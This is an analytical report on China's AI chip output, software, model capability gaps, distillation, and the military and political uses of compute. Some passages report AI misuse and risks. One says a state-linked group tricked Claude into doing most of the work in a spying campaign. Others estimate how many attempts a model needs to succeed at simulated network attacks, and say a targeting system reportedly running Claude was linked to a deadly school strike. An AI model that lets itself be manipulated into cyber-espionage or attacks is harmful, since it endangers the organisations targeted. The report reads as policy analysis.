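Chinese customers received about 2 million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei 572,000. Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin together supplied about 390,000.

Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but like Huawei, it needs SMIC wafers and HBM. MetaX and Biren make fewer chips, and theirs are GPUs, which are more like Nvidia's products. MetaX says its C600 is made with a wholly Chinese process.

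These companies give buyers more choice, but they add less to national output than their separate targets suggest. While HBM is scarce, any supply that goes to Cambricon is unavailable to Huawei. Epoch AI expects this competition to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. It estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, so Chinese chipmakers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

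Chinese makers will probably take most of the home market for AI accelerators. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect them to reach 90%. But a large market share doesn't mean buyers have enough chips. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off selling its new clusters abroad because it can't meet demand in China.

### Why the estimates differ

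*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a model from Epoch AI in which Nvidia delivers over 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has 6.6 times the peak speed. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's output could reach 6% of Nvidia's, but Nvidia would still produce about 17 times as much.

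Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar result in December 2025. He put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei makes more chips each year, but the percentage falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

The disagreement over the number of chips is larger. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder. The gap is probably partly because SemiAnalysis counted everything Huawei would ship, including chips built from its stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies, while Kessler was talking about production capacity. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone, which fits SemiAnalysis' figure much better than Kessler's.

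Dies and chips are also easy to confuse. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. At two dies per chip, that would make up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei's output in 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
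| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei's output in 2026 | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire | Huawei's output in 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Kessler | Huawei's capacity in 2025 | At most 200,000 chips |
| SemiAnalysis, via The Decoder | Huawei's shipments in 2025 | 805,000 chips |
| Bogaart and colleagues | Compute installed in China since 2022 | About 10% of the world's |

China's share of installed compute is higher than its share of production because it has bought many Nvidia chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by SemiAnalysis, puts the US share of deployed compute at more than 70%, in agreement with Bogaart and colleagues. Neither figure shows how much compute Chinese companies can use, because these companies also rent chips in other countries.

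The most relevant estimate of what China could produce without foreign suppliers falls between the first two rows of the table. It should include Huawei's 950PRs, which use LPDDR and so don't need foreign memory, but not the 910Cs. Adding the 950PRs to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. All these figures are based on peak speed, so they overstate the 950PR's performance in tasks that need fast memory.

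### Can bigger clusters make up for weaker chips?

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, then its chairman, said in 2025 that the company would meet demand using the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland." Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 GPUs in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 accelerators across 16 racks. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to connect 8,192.

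TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 systems that use its 910C chip. If each system has 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total, which would be a large share of all the 910Cs made.

In an Nvidia rack, all 72 GPUs can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips but can't with the 8,192 in its SuperPoD, so it connects them in levels. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and further switches join eight pods. Each chip can send out about 1 terabyte a second, slightly more than one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but data going to a distant pod shares the route with other traffic and may have to wait.

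Huawei's SuperPoD suits some models better than others. Many large language models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. An operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so each chip stores fewer weights, and the messages between chips are small. If the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, the slower routes between distant ones don't matter much. Huawei hasn't published figures on how the SuperPoD performs when distant chips all communicate at once.

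A large cluster has only the computing power of the chips in it. Good links between the chips let them spend more of their time working, but don't add to that power. With 8,192 chips at 1 petaFLOPS each, an Atlas 950 SuperPoD has the same peak 8-bit speed as 470 Rubin GPUs, or six and a half Nvidia racks. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a planned "SuperCluster" with almost a million Ascend 960s. At the 8-bit speed in Huawei's 2025 plan, it would use up everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028.

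China's plentiful electricity is also only a limited help, because it can't make up for a shortage of memory. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so its operators can more easily run inefficient chips and the thousands of optical links between them. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators drew two kilowatts, including cooling, the whole year's production would need 3 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of China's electricity. Power is therefore unlikely to limit China soon, whereas American developers have struggled to get enough of it.

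### The software gap

An accelerator's software divides a model among the chips, schedules the movement of data, and turns each layer into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has been in use since 2007. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

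Software can affect performance as much as a new generation of chips does. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

Those results are a reason for caution about a recent claim for Huawei. Downing (2026) reports in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models on the GB300. MiniMax made the comparison itself, and it involves different models as well as different chips. A model that reads half as much data per token as its rivals would cancel out the GB300's twofold advantage in bandwidth. Still, if the figure holds up in ordinary use, a Chinese company can serve customers at a competitive speed with a chip that has a seventh of the B300's 4-bit speed, which is what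 matters in practice to an operator.

Running a finished model is also an easier software problem than training one. Developers can use vLLM Ascend, a version of the popular open-source inference program vLLM. Tao says it supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Huawei has made all of CANN open source, so outside programmers can find and fix its faults, and has connected it to common tools such as PyTorch. The 950 also has new circuits for the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make existing code easier to move.

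FlagOS, a project led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, provides a common software layer for China's many incompatible accelerators, so that a developer can write a calculation once and compile it for chips from several makers. This would make it easier to use whatever chips are available. Smaller makers such as MetaX would benefit most, because they can't afford to build a complete software system alone. However, code written for a common layer usually runs somewhat slower than code written for one chip, and this matters most in large training runs.

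American controls may speed up work on Huawei's software by giving Chinese developers a reason to use its Ascend chips and report their faults. But better software can only bring a chip closer to its peak speed. If Nvidia's chips ran at 40% of their peak and Huawei's at 20%, the 26-fold gap in 2026 production would be a 52-fold gap in usable computing power. If better software raised Huawei's chips to 40% as well, the gap would return to 26-fold.

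## How soon could new Chinese hardware change the race at the AI frontier?

For most of 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test, and the gap has probably widened since October. Chinese companies have trained large models on domestic chips, but Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the American frontier, relied on Nvidia chips outside China.

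Better conventional accelerators could help train leading Chinese models from about 2028. A new kind of device, such as Peking University's analogue solver or Fudan's memory, would need at least five years, and quite possibly ten, to reach that point. If sales of AI compute keep growing at their present rate, they will be about 100 times larger in five years.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

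A gap in months usually means the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. To measure it, testers have to place models of different ages on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a formula that researchers first developed for exams taken by people:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the通 test difficulties and model abilities that best fit all the results together. Its tests cover cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. In April, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

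The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI works for one side in this race, but it had less room than DeepSeek to pick flattering tests because it committed to its tests before it saw the results. Two of them weren't public, so developers had little chance to train for those. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

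Epoch AI, which builds a similar scale from many existing benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, though this isn't strictly a comparison of countries. In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

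Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap in July. It beat the newest American models in a test of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had been reset overnight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put K3 about 1.5 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's scale. The Artificial Analysis index gave more weight to agents and short coding tasks, which were K3's strengths.

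K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

Artificial Analysis (2026) made its index harder in October by adding more private tests and more scientific work. On the new tests, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap between open and closed models had been three points on the old tests, and it widened to 12 because the tests changed, not because American models suddenly improved. It has since grown to 18 points on the new tests. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, gives the latest scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro.

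Some reports describe the gap as a small percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. The Stanford figure comes from Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026). Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer and turns their votes into a rating, much like a chess rating. If the top rating is about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is 40 points, so people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Voters may see little difference between two good replies to an ordinary question, even when one model is far better at a long research task.

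All these lags are backward-looking. The gap can also be measured forward, as the time China will take to reach today's American level. The two measures would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady pace. But scaling01 estimates that Chinese models won't match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until around March 2027. That is a forward-looking gap of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one.

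### What Chinese chips have trained

At least three Chinese companies report large training runs on domestic hardware. The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) describes these runs, citing the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The table also includes DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 and, for comparison, Kimi K3.

| Model | Developer | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan, a delivery company | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Finished training in June 2026 |
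| Xing 4.1 Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | Every stage from pretraining to inference; released in December 2026 |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Chinese chips, number not given | Finished pretraining |
| R2 | DeepSeek | Ascend, then Nvidia | No complete run on Ascend |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Nvidia chips, mostly outside China | Released in July 2026 |

China Telecom adapted its 285-billion-parameter model and its training software to Huawei's chips, which made training 15 to 30% faster. Running at 18 to 40% of peak speed, 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would take six to 14 weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP, but one to three years to perform 10^26.

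Meituan's cluster is more significant. If its accelerators are as fast as the 910C, 50,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks to five months. Even at the faster rate, they would need about two years to reach the nearly 10^27 FLOP reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are estimates of what the hardware could do, because the reports don't say how much compute either company used. They also rely on the companies' own accounts, and neither company has published logs of speed and failures.

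Still, the runs show that Chinese hardware can train large models from start to finish, though they haven't yet produced the models that determine China's position in the race. The leading open-weight models in October came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to CAISI, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro can run on Ascend chips, but it may have been trained on other chips.

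Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and this access was vital to training K3, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information. K3 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese chips can do, though it is good evidence of Moonshot's skill. In November, Washington began to require licences for such overseas access in several countries, and Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

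### Can better methods replace compute?

Epoch AI's figures give some support to the view that Chinese labs can build competitive models with less compute. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much and got about the same score. Part of R1's strength came from reasoning at length before it answered, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, used a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher. For comparison, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about eight points above GPT-5.

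Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations, so a developer can get close to the frontier, or even advance it, with a training run that Meituan's cluster might manage. American controls have also pushed Chinese researchers towards saving compute. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022 Chinese researchers put more emphasis on subjects such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every parameter.

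Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to save compute. Qi explains that in a programming task, the most useful output may be the record of how the stronger model explored the code, ran tests and recovered from mistakes. Anthropic said in February that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies haven't confirmed all the details.

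If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. A pretraining run on 40 trillion tokens uses over 1,000 times as many, so distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. It could matter much more in later training, where fairly few good examples can teach a skill.

DeepSeek's own researchers seem to think distillation matters. The Information reported that, in internal discussions in October, they put the gap at three to six months and estimated that it could widen to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying harder to stop it since September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

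A developer can only distil a model that already exists, so distillation helps a follower stay close but doesn't help it take the lead. It may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak results in hacking, which is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so provide few examples to copy.

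### Where the shortage shows

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. Suppose the run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer first tries 200 ideas at 1% of that scale. The experiments then take 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as the run. A rival with a tenth of the compute for experiments can try only 20 ideas at that scale and has to choose them well. It can also wait to see what works for other developers, which takes less compute but keeps it behind. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

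Huawei's estimated output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week at 18% of peak speed if all the chips were in one cluster. China therefore has enough chips for a training run of that size. It has trouble supplying enough computing power for a dozen competing companies to carry out many such runs, do the experiments behind them and serve customers at the same time.

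Agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, add to the demand. To train one, a developer lets the model attempt a task many times in a simulated or real software environment and rewards the attempts that succeed. Each attempt may involve hours of writing code and running tests. Qi points out that Chinese companies have cut the cost of pretraining but still have to pay for this stage.

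Developers also use agents for their own research. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company, but a simple example shows why such a speedup worries Qi. If two countries improve at the same pace, six months apart, and only the leader then speeds up 1.9-fold, the follower is about nine months behind a year later. At its unchanged pace, it needs about 17 more months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

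The example understates China's prospects if Chinese laboratories get a similar boost from their own models, and they surely get some. But they have fewer chips to run agents on, so a compute shortage could now slow their research as well as limit the size of their models.

Chinese developers themselves report a shortage of compute. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December that a lack of compute had been the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model, which he scored 50 out of 100. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November but may slip to 2027 because of American limits on compute, according to a summary of a related article in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Even in Global Times, which usually stresses Chinese progress, the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because of the cost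 of building large training clusters.

The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different things. Efficient methods and distillation greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a level of capability that another company has already reached. Going beyond that level still takes a lot of compute, because a company has to find out what works.

### From a new device to a trained model

New hardware affects the frontier only after somebody has trained a model on it. The table adds up the months each step takes. The figures are rough assumptions, and the software row counts only the work left once chips are available.

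| Step | New kind of device | Better conventional accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Product development | 30–60 | 12–24 |
| Factory ramp | 12–36 | 6–12 |
| Remaining software | 9–24 | 3–6 |
| Building a cluster | 6–12 | 3–6 |
| Training run | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Total | 60–138 (5 to 11½ years) | 27–54 (2¼ to 4½ years) |

Product development takes longest for a new kind of device, because its makers have to turn a small array into a complete accelerator. As the factory increases production, engineers find out why chips fail and change the manufacturing process. Each correction is slow if SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged accelerator. Software problems can delay the use of even a finished chip, as DeepSeek found with R2.

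Five years would therefore be very fast for a device that is now a single cell or a small array. Judging by the history of FinFETs and EUV, any that succeed are more likely to arrive in the second half of the 2030s.

Conventional chips have a head start because the factories and much of the software already exist. Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT in early 2027. The steps after development would take 15 to 30 months, so the first leading models trained on it might appear between spring 2028 and autumn 2029. A company that fits the chips into an existing cluster could be quicker. The first leading models trained on an Ascend with LogicFolding, due around 2030, would appear in about 2031 to 2033. Optical links work with ordinary accelerators, so they could arrive earlier than analogue chips or Fudan's memory.

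### A market 100 times larger

The competition keeps moving during these years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. Over five years, or 60 months, that gives

growth = 2^(60/9) ≈ 100

A factory that could supply 10% of the computing power sold today would supply 0.1% of sales in five years if its output stayed the same. To supply 10% then, it would have to produce ten times as much computing power as the whole world buys now.

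This growth may not last, because chipmakers could run short of factories, power or customers. The market would grow 32-fold in five years if sales doubled every 12 months, but only tenfold if they doubled every 18 months. Even tenfold growth would turn a promising new factory into a minor supplier unless it expanded too.

Individual chips also improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.32 years. At that rate, the best GPU will be about 14 times as fast in five years. If a new device took five years to develop, one designed to be ten times as fast as today's best GPU would be slower than the best GPU available when it was ready, and a 1,000-fold lead would shrink to about 70-fold.

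A true 70-fold lead would still change the race, because China could then match Nvidia's output with 1.4% as many chips, and the size of the market would hardly matter. But the lead would have to apply to nearly all the work of training, including memory and the links between chips. The 1,000-fold lead projected for Peking University's solver does not apply that broadly.

Better conventional chips face a smaller version of the same problem. The market would grow eightfold in 27 months, so Huawei would have to produce eight times as much computing power to keep its share. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than its total output in 2026. New Ascend chips could let one or two Chinese companies train large models without Nvidia. That would be an important change for them, but Chinese companies still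 couldn't run as many experiments or agents as their American rivals.

### If AI progress is fast

The faster AI is forecast to progress, the less important novel devices become. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to scaling01, this length has been doubling about every four months in software engineering. Starting from one working day, it would reach 64 working days in two years and 512, or about two working years, in three if the trend continued.

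This trend could easily slow down, but if it lasts even until 2029, AI will be able to do a large share of AI research before any device now in the laboratory reaches production. How much each country gains from that change would then depend on chips that are already in production or nearly ready. For China, these are mainly the Ascend 950 and 960, whatever memory it can make or obtain, and the Nvidia chips it already has or can still rent.

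New devices matter most if AI progress is slow, or if governments or companies deliberately slow it, because a ten-year project can affect the race only if the race is still undecided when the project ends. China may have good reasons to pay for such projects anyway, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance and because better memory and sensors are useful outside frontier AI.

### Can AI speed up chipmaking?

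AI could also shorten the delay. Qi notes that Google DeepMind already uses its AlphaEvolve system to improve algorithms and computing infrastructure. Chip design has also become a standard subject for testing models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks from fields including chip design, hardware design and materials science.

How much AI could shorten the delay depends on how much of the work it can do on a computer. Suppose that half of the 30 months of product development in the five-year case is design, and the rest is making and testing prototypes. AI could then help with 15 months of design and nine months of software, or 24 of the 60 months. If it made this work ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 38 months, and the market would have grown 19-fold by then instead of 100-fold.

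The remaining 36 months go into factories, buildings and the training run. AI may help there too, for example by tracing defects to a faulty step, but engineers still have to wait for the next wafers to see whether a correction worked. Laboratories that make two-dimensional materials or resistive cells face the same wait and know less about what goes wrong.

China could gain soonest from better software. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 in a test of writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a calculation efficiently on a chip. The test used GPUs, and models have probably been trained on much less code for Huawei's Ascend chips. But if K3 or its successors can write good Ascend kernels, Chinese companies could within months get more out of the chips they already own. American companies can use AI in the same way, and they have more chips and, at present, better models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2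 Astra came first in Kan and colleagues' tests, so faster chip design wouldn't necessarily favour China.

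## What would more Chinese compute change in military and political power?

China could gain power from AI without overtaking the best American models. Training the most capable model requires the largest data centres, but a country can also turn compute into power without them, by running many copies of a good model, putting chips into weapons and sensors, or supplying other countries with chips and models.

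| Route to power | Hardware it needs | What more Chinese compute would change |
|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable model | Tens of thousands of fast accelerators in one cluster | China could stay closer to the frontier, if its output grew faster than its rivals' |
| Running many copies | Accelerators with fast memory, at one site or many | More cyber operations, intelligence analysis and research at once |
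| Weapons and sensors | One small, low-power chip in each device | Little in numbers, but possibly faster reactions and longer battery life |
| Supplying other countries | Spare accelerators, or just open models | China could export AI chips in quantity |

### Many copies of a good model

Separate copies of a model barely need to communicate, so an operator can spread them over ordinary data centres. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT produces 1,589 tokens a second when running MiniMax's M4 model, as MiniMax reports, one chip could run about 30 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A thousand chips could run about 30,000 agents, which might translate intercepted messages or look for weaknesses in computer networks.

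Large numbers can partly make up for a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, review the British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

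chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while an American model that succeeds in 65% of attempts would need three. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one attempt in a similar simulation at about £65. At that price, K3's 19 extra attempts would cost about £1,200.

But extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do at all. In a test on 41 flaws in a browser engine, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Real defenders would also notice repeated failures, since current models' attacks tend to be noisy. More compute would therefore help China most against poorly defended networks.

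Attackers don't always need their own hardware. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its service. With enough good Chinese models and chips, such a group could work where no American company can watch it or cut it off.

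### What China's military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its purchasing requests, partly to attract companies outside the traditional arms industry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to detect ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The published requests exclude classified projects and don't show which systems worked.

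The PLA also gets AI from civilian companies. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In another request, from May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The military therefore benefits when Chinese companies can train better models, even if it never buys a large cluster itself.

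The Chinese military's known chip purchases are small. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and is on a US blacklist, bought two Nvidia H200s for its management school. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) adds that the university's cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) identifies a network of 374 companies in more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records. Some suppliers hid American accelerators inside "domestic" servers.

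Even a thousand requests for 16 H100s each would total 16,000 chips, with about 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. China could already supply that much itself, so its military probably buys Nvidia chips more for their software and performance than because it lacks an alternative. A researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, says military buyers are moving towards Huawei. Reuters couldn't confirm the shift, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but it found that organisations linked to the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips.

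For these users, more Chinese production would mainly make their chip supply more secure. It would matter more if the PLA began running thousands of AI agents continuously, which might not show up in public purchasing records.

### AI in the war on Iran

The United States has used AI in combat on a much larger scale. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

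One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

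Faster chips can help an army produce a list of targets sooner, but they can't correct an outdated record of what a building is used for. They may make the problem worse if people have less time to check each target. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) argues that armed forces shouldn't compete simply to deploy AI. An army also has to collect good data, build models that suit its needs and get those models into working systems.

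Another lesson from the war, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026), is that cheap drones and AI are reducing America's technological advantage by letting smaller states and armed groups do more damage. Iran is not a leader in AI chips, so its example suggests that a country can benefit from military AI without a frontier data centre.

### Radar, radio and drones

A shortage of AI accelerators is unlikely to limit China's drone production, because a drone needs only a chip that can recognise objects and steer on a few watts. If the chip measured 50 square millimetres, a wafer would yield about 1,150 working chips at 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, the rate in Epoch AI's example for SMIC. A million drones with one chip each would need about 870 wafers, less than half a day's output from SMIC's most advanced factory lines.

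New kinds of device could improve drones and sensors well before they help to train large models. Peking University's analogue solver is well suited to radar and radio receivers, which combine signals from several antennas to cancel interference. Suppose a jammer's signal reaches two antennas in step, while the wanted signal reaches them half a cycle apart. Subtracting one antenna's signal from the other cancels the jamming and doubles the wanted signal.

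With many antennas, the receiver has to solve

Rw = s

Here R describes how the interference at each antenna relates to the interference at every other, s describes the direction of the wanted signal, and w is the set of weights for combining the antennas' signals. The analogue solver is built for this kind of matrix equation, and the receiver has to solve it again whenever the interference changes.

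For 128 antennas, a digital chip needs about 700,000 multiplications, or 2.8 million if it tracks both amplitude and phase. At a trillion multiplications a second, that takes about three microseconds, so digital chips are already fast enough. To do better, an analogue chip would have to use less power or finish sooner, counting the time needed to write each new R into its cells. Its makers would also have to show that it works despite heat and vibration.

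The short delay of ACCEL, an optical chip, would also be useful in a fast drone if engineers could shrink the chip's optics. Fudan's planned 100-megabit memory would be big enough to hold a simple image-recognition model, and would keep it when the power is off.

### Supplying other countries

The supplier of a model can have a lot of power over its users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

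A country that has downloaded an open Chinese model can't lose it in this way. This makes Chinese models attractive but gives Beijing less leverage. China gains influence more indirectly, as developers build their products and research around its models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, although the models hardly appear in American patents.

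Hardware creates more lasting dependence because buyers need repairs, software updates and eventually replacements. An analysis from Fudan University describes American chips and compute as strategic resources that Washington can tie to political alignment, and China could use its own in the same way. For now, Huawei has too few chips to sell its new clusters abroad. Higher production could change this soon, since many foreign customers need a reliable system for running models more than the fastest chip.

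### Could a small lead be decisive?

Some strategists think a lead of a few months could become permanent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) bases its case on AI systems that do AI research without human help. A country that built such systems first could improve its models much faster than its rivals, then use them to design weapons and perhaps defeat a rival's nuclear forces.

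If automation made research ten times as fast, a leader that automated six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. On this view, new Chinese hardware matters only if it arrives before research becomes automated, and in large enough quantities to run many AI researchers and their experiments. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith called compute the factor most likely to decide the competition and said China's chips were falling further behind.

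Critics doubt that better AI would turn into power so easily. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with human-level AI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that an enemy can make itself unpredictable. If an attacker picks one of two roads at random and the defender can guard only one, even a perfect reasoner will guess wrong half the time.

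AI might still help a great deal, because better sensors could show the defender which road the attacker took. A short lead is most dangerous in cyber operations, where a new model can have an effect within days. Missiles and ships need factories, test ranges and trained crews, and China already has enormous manufacturing capacity. A country with that capacity could be behind in AI research and still turn good designs into weapons sooner than the leader.

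### Does spreading AI matter more?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economy, which takes decades and depends on a broad supply of engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States overtook its rivals by training many more mechanical engineers and using machine tools across its industries.

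Chinese policy seems close to this view. Chan told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for human-level AI. But Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so a policy of wide adoption may not succeed.

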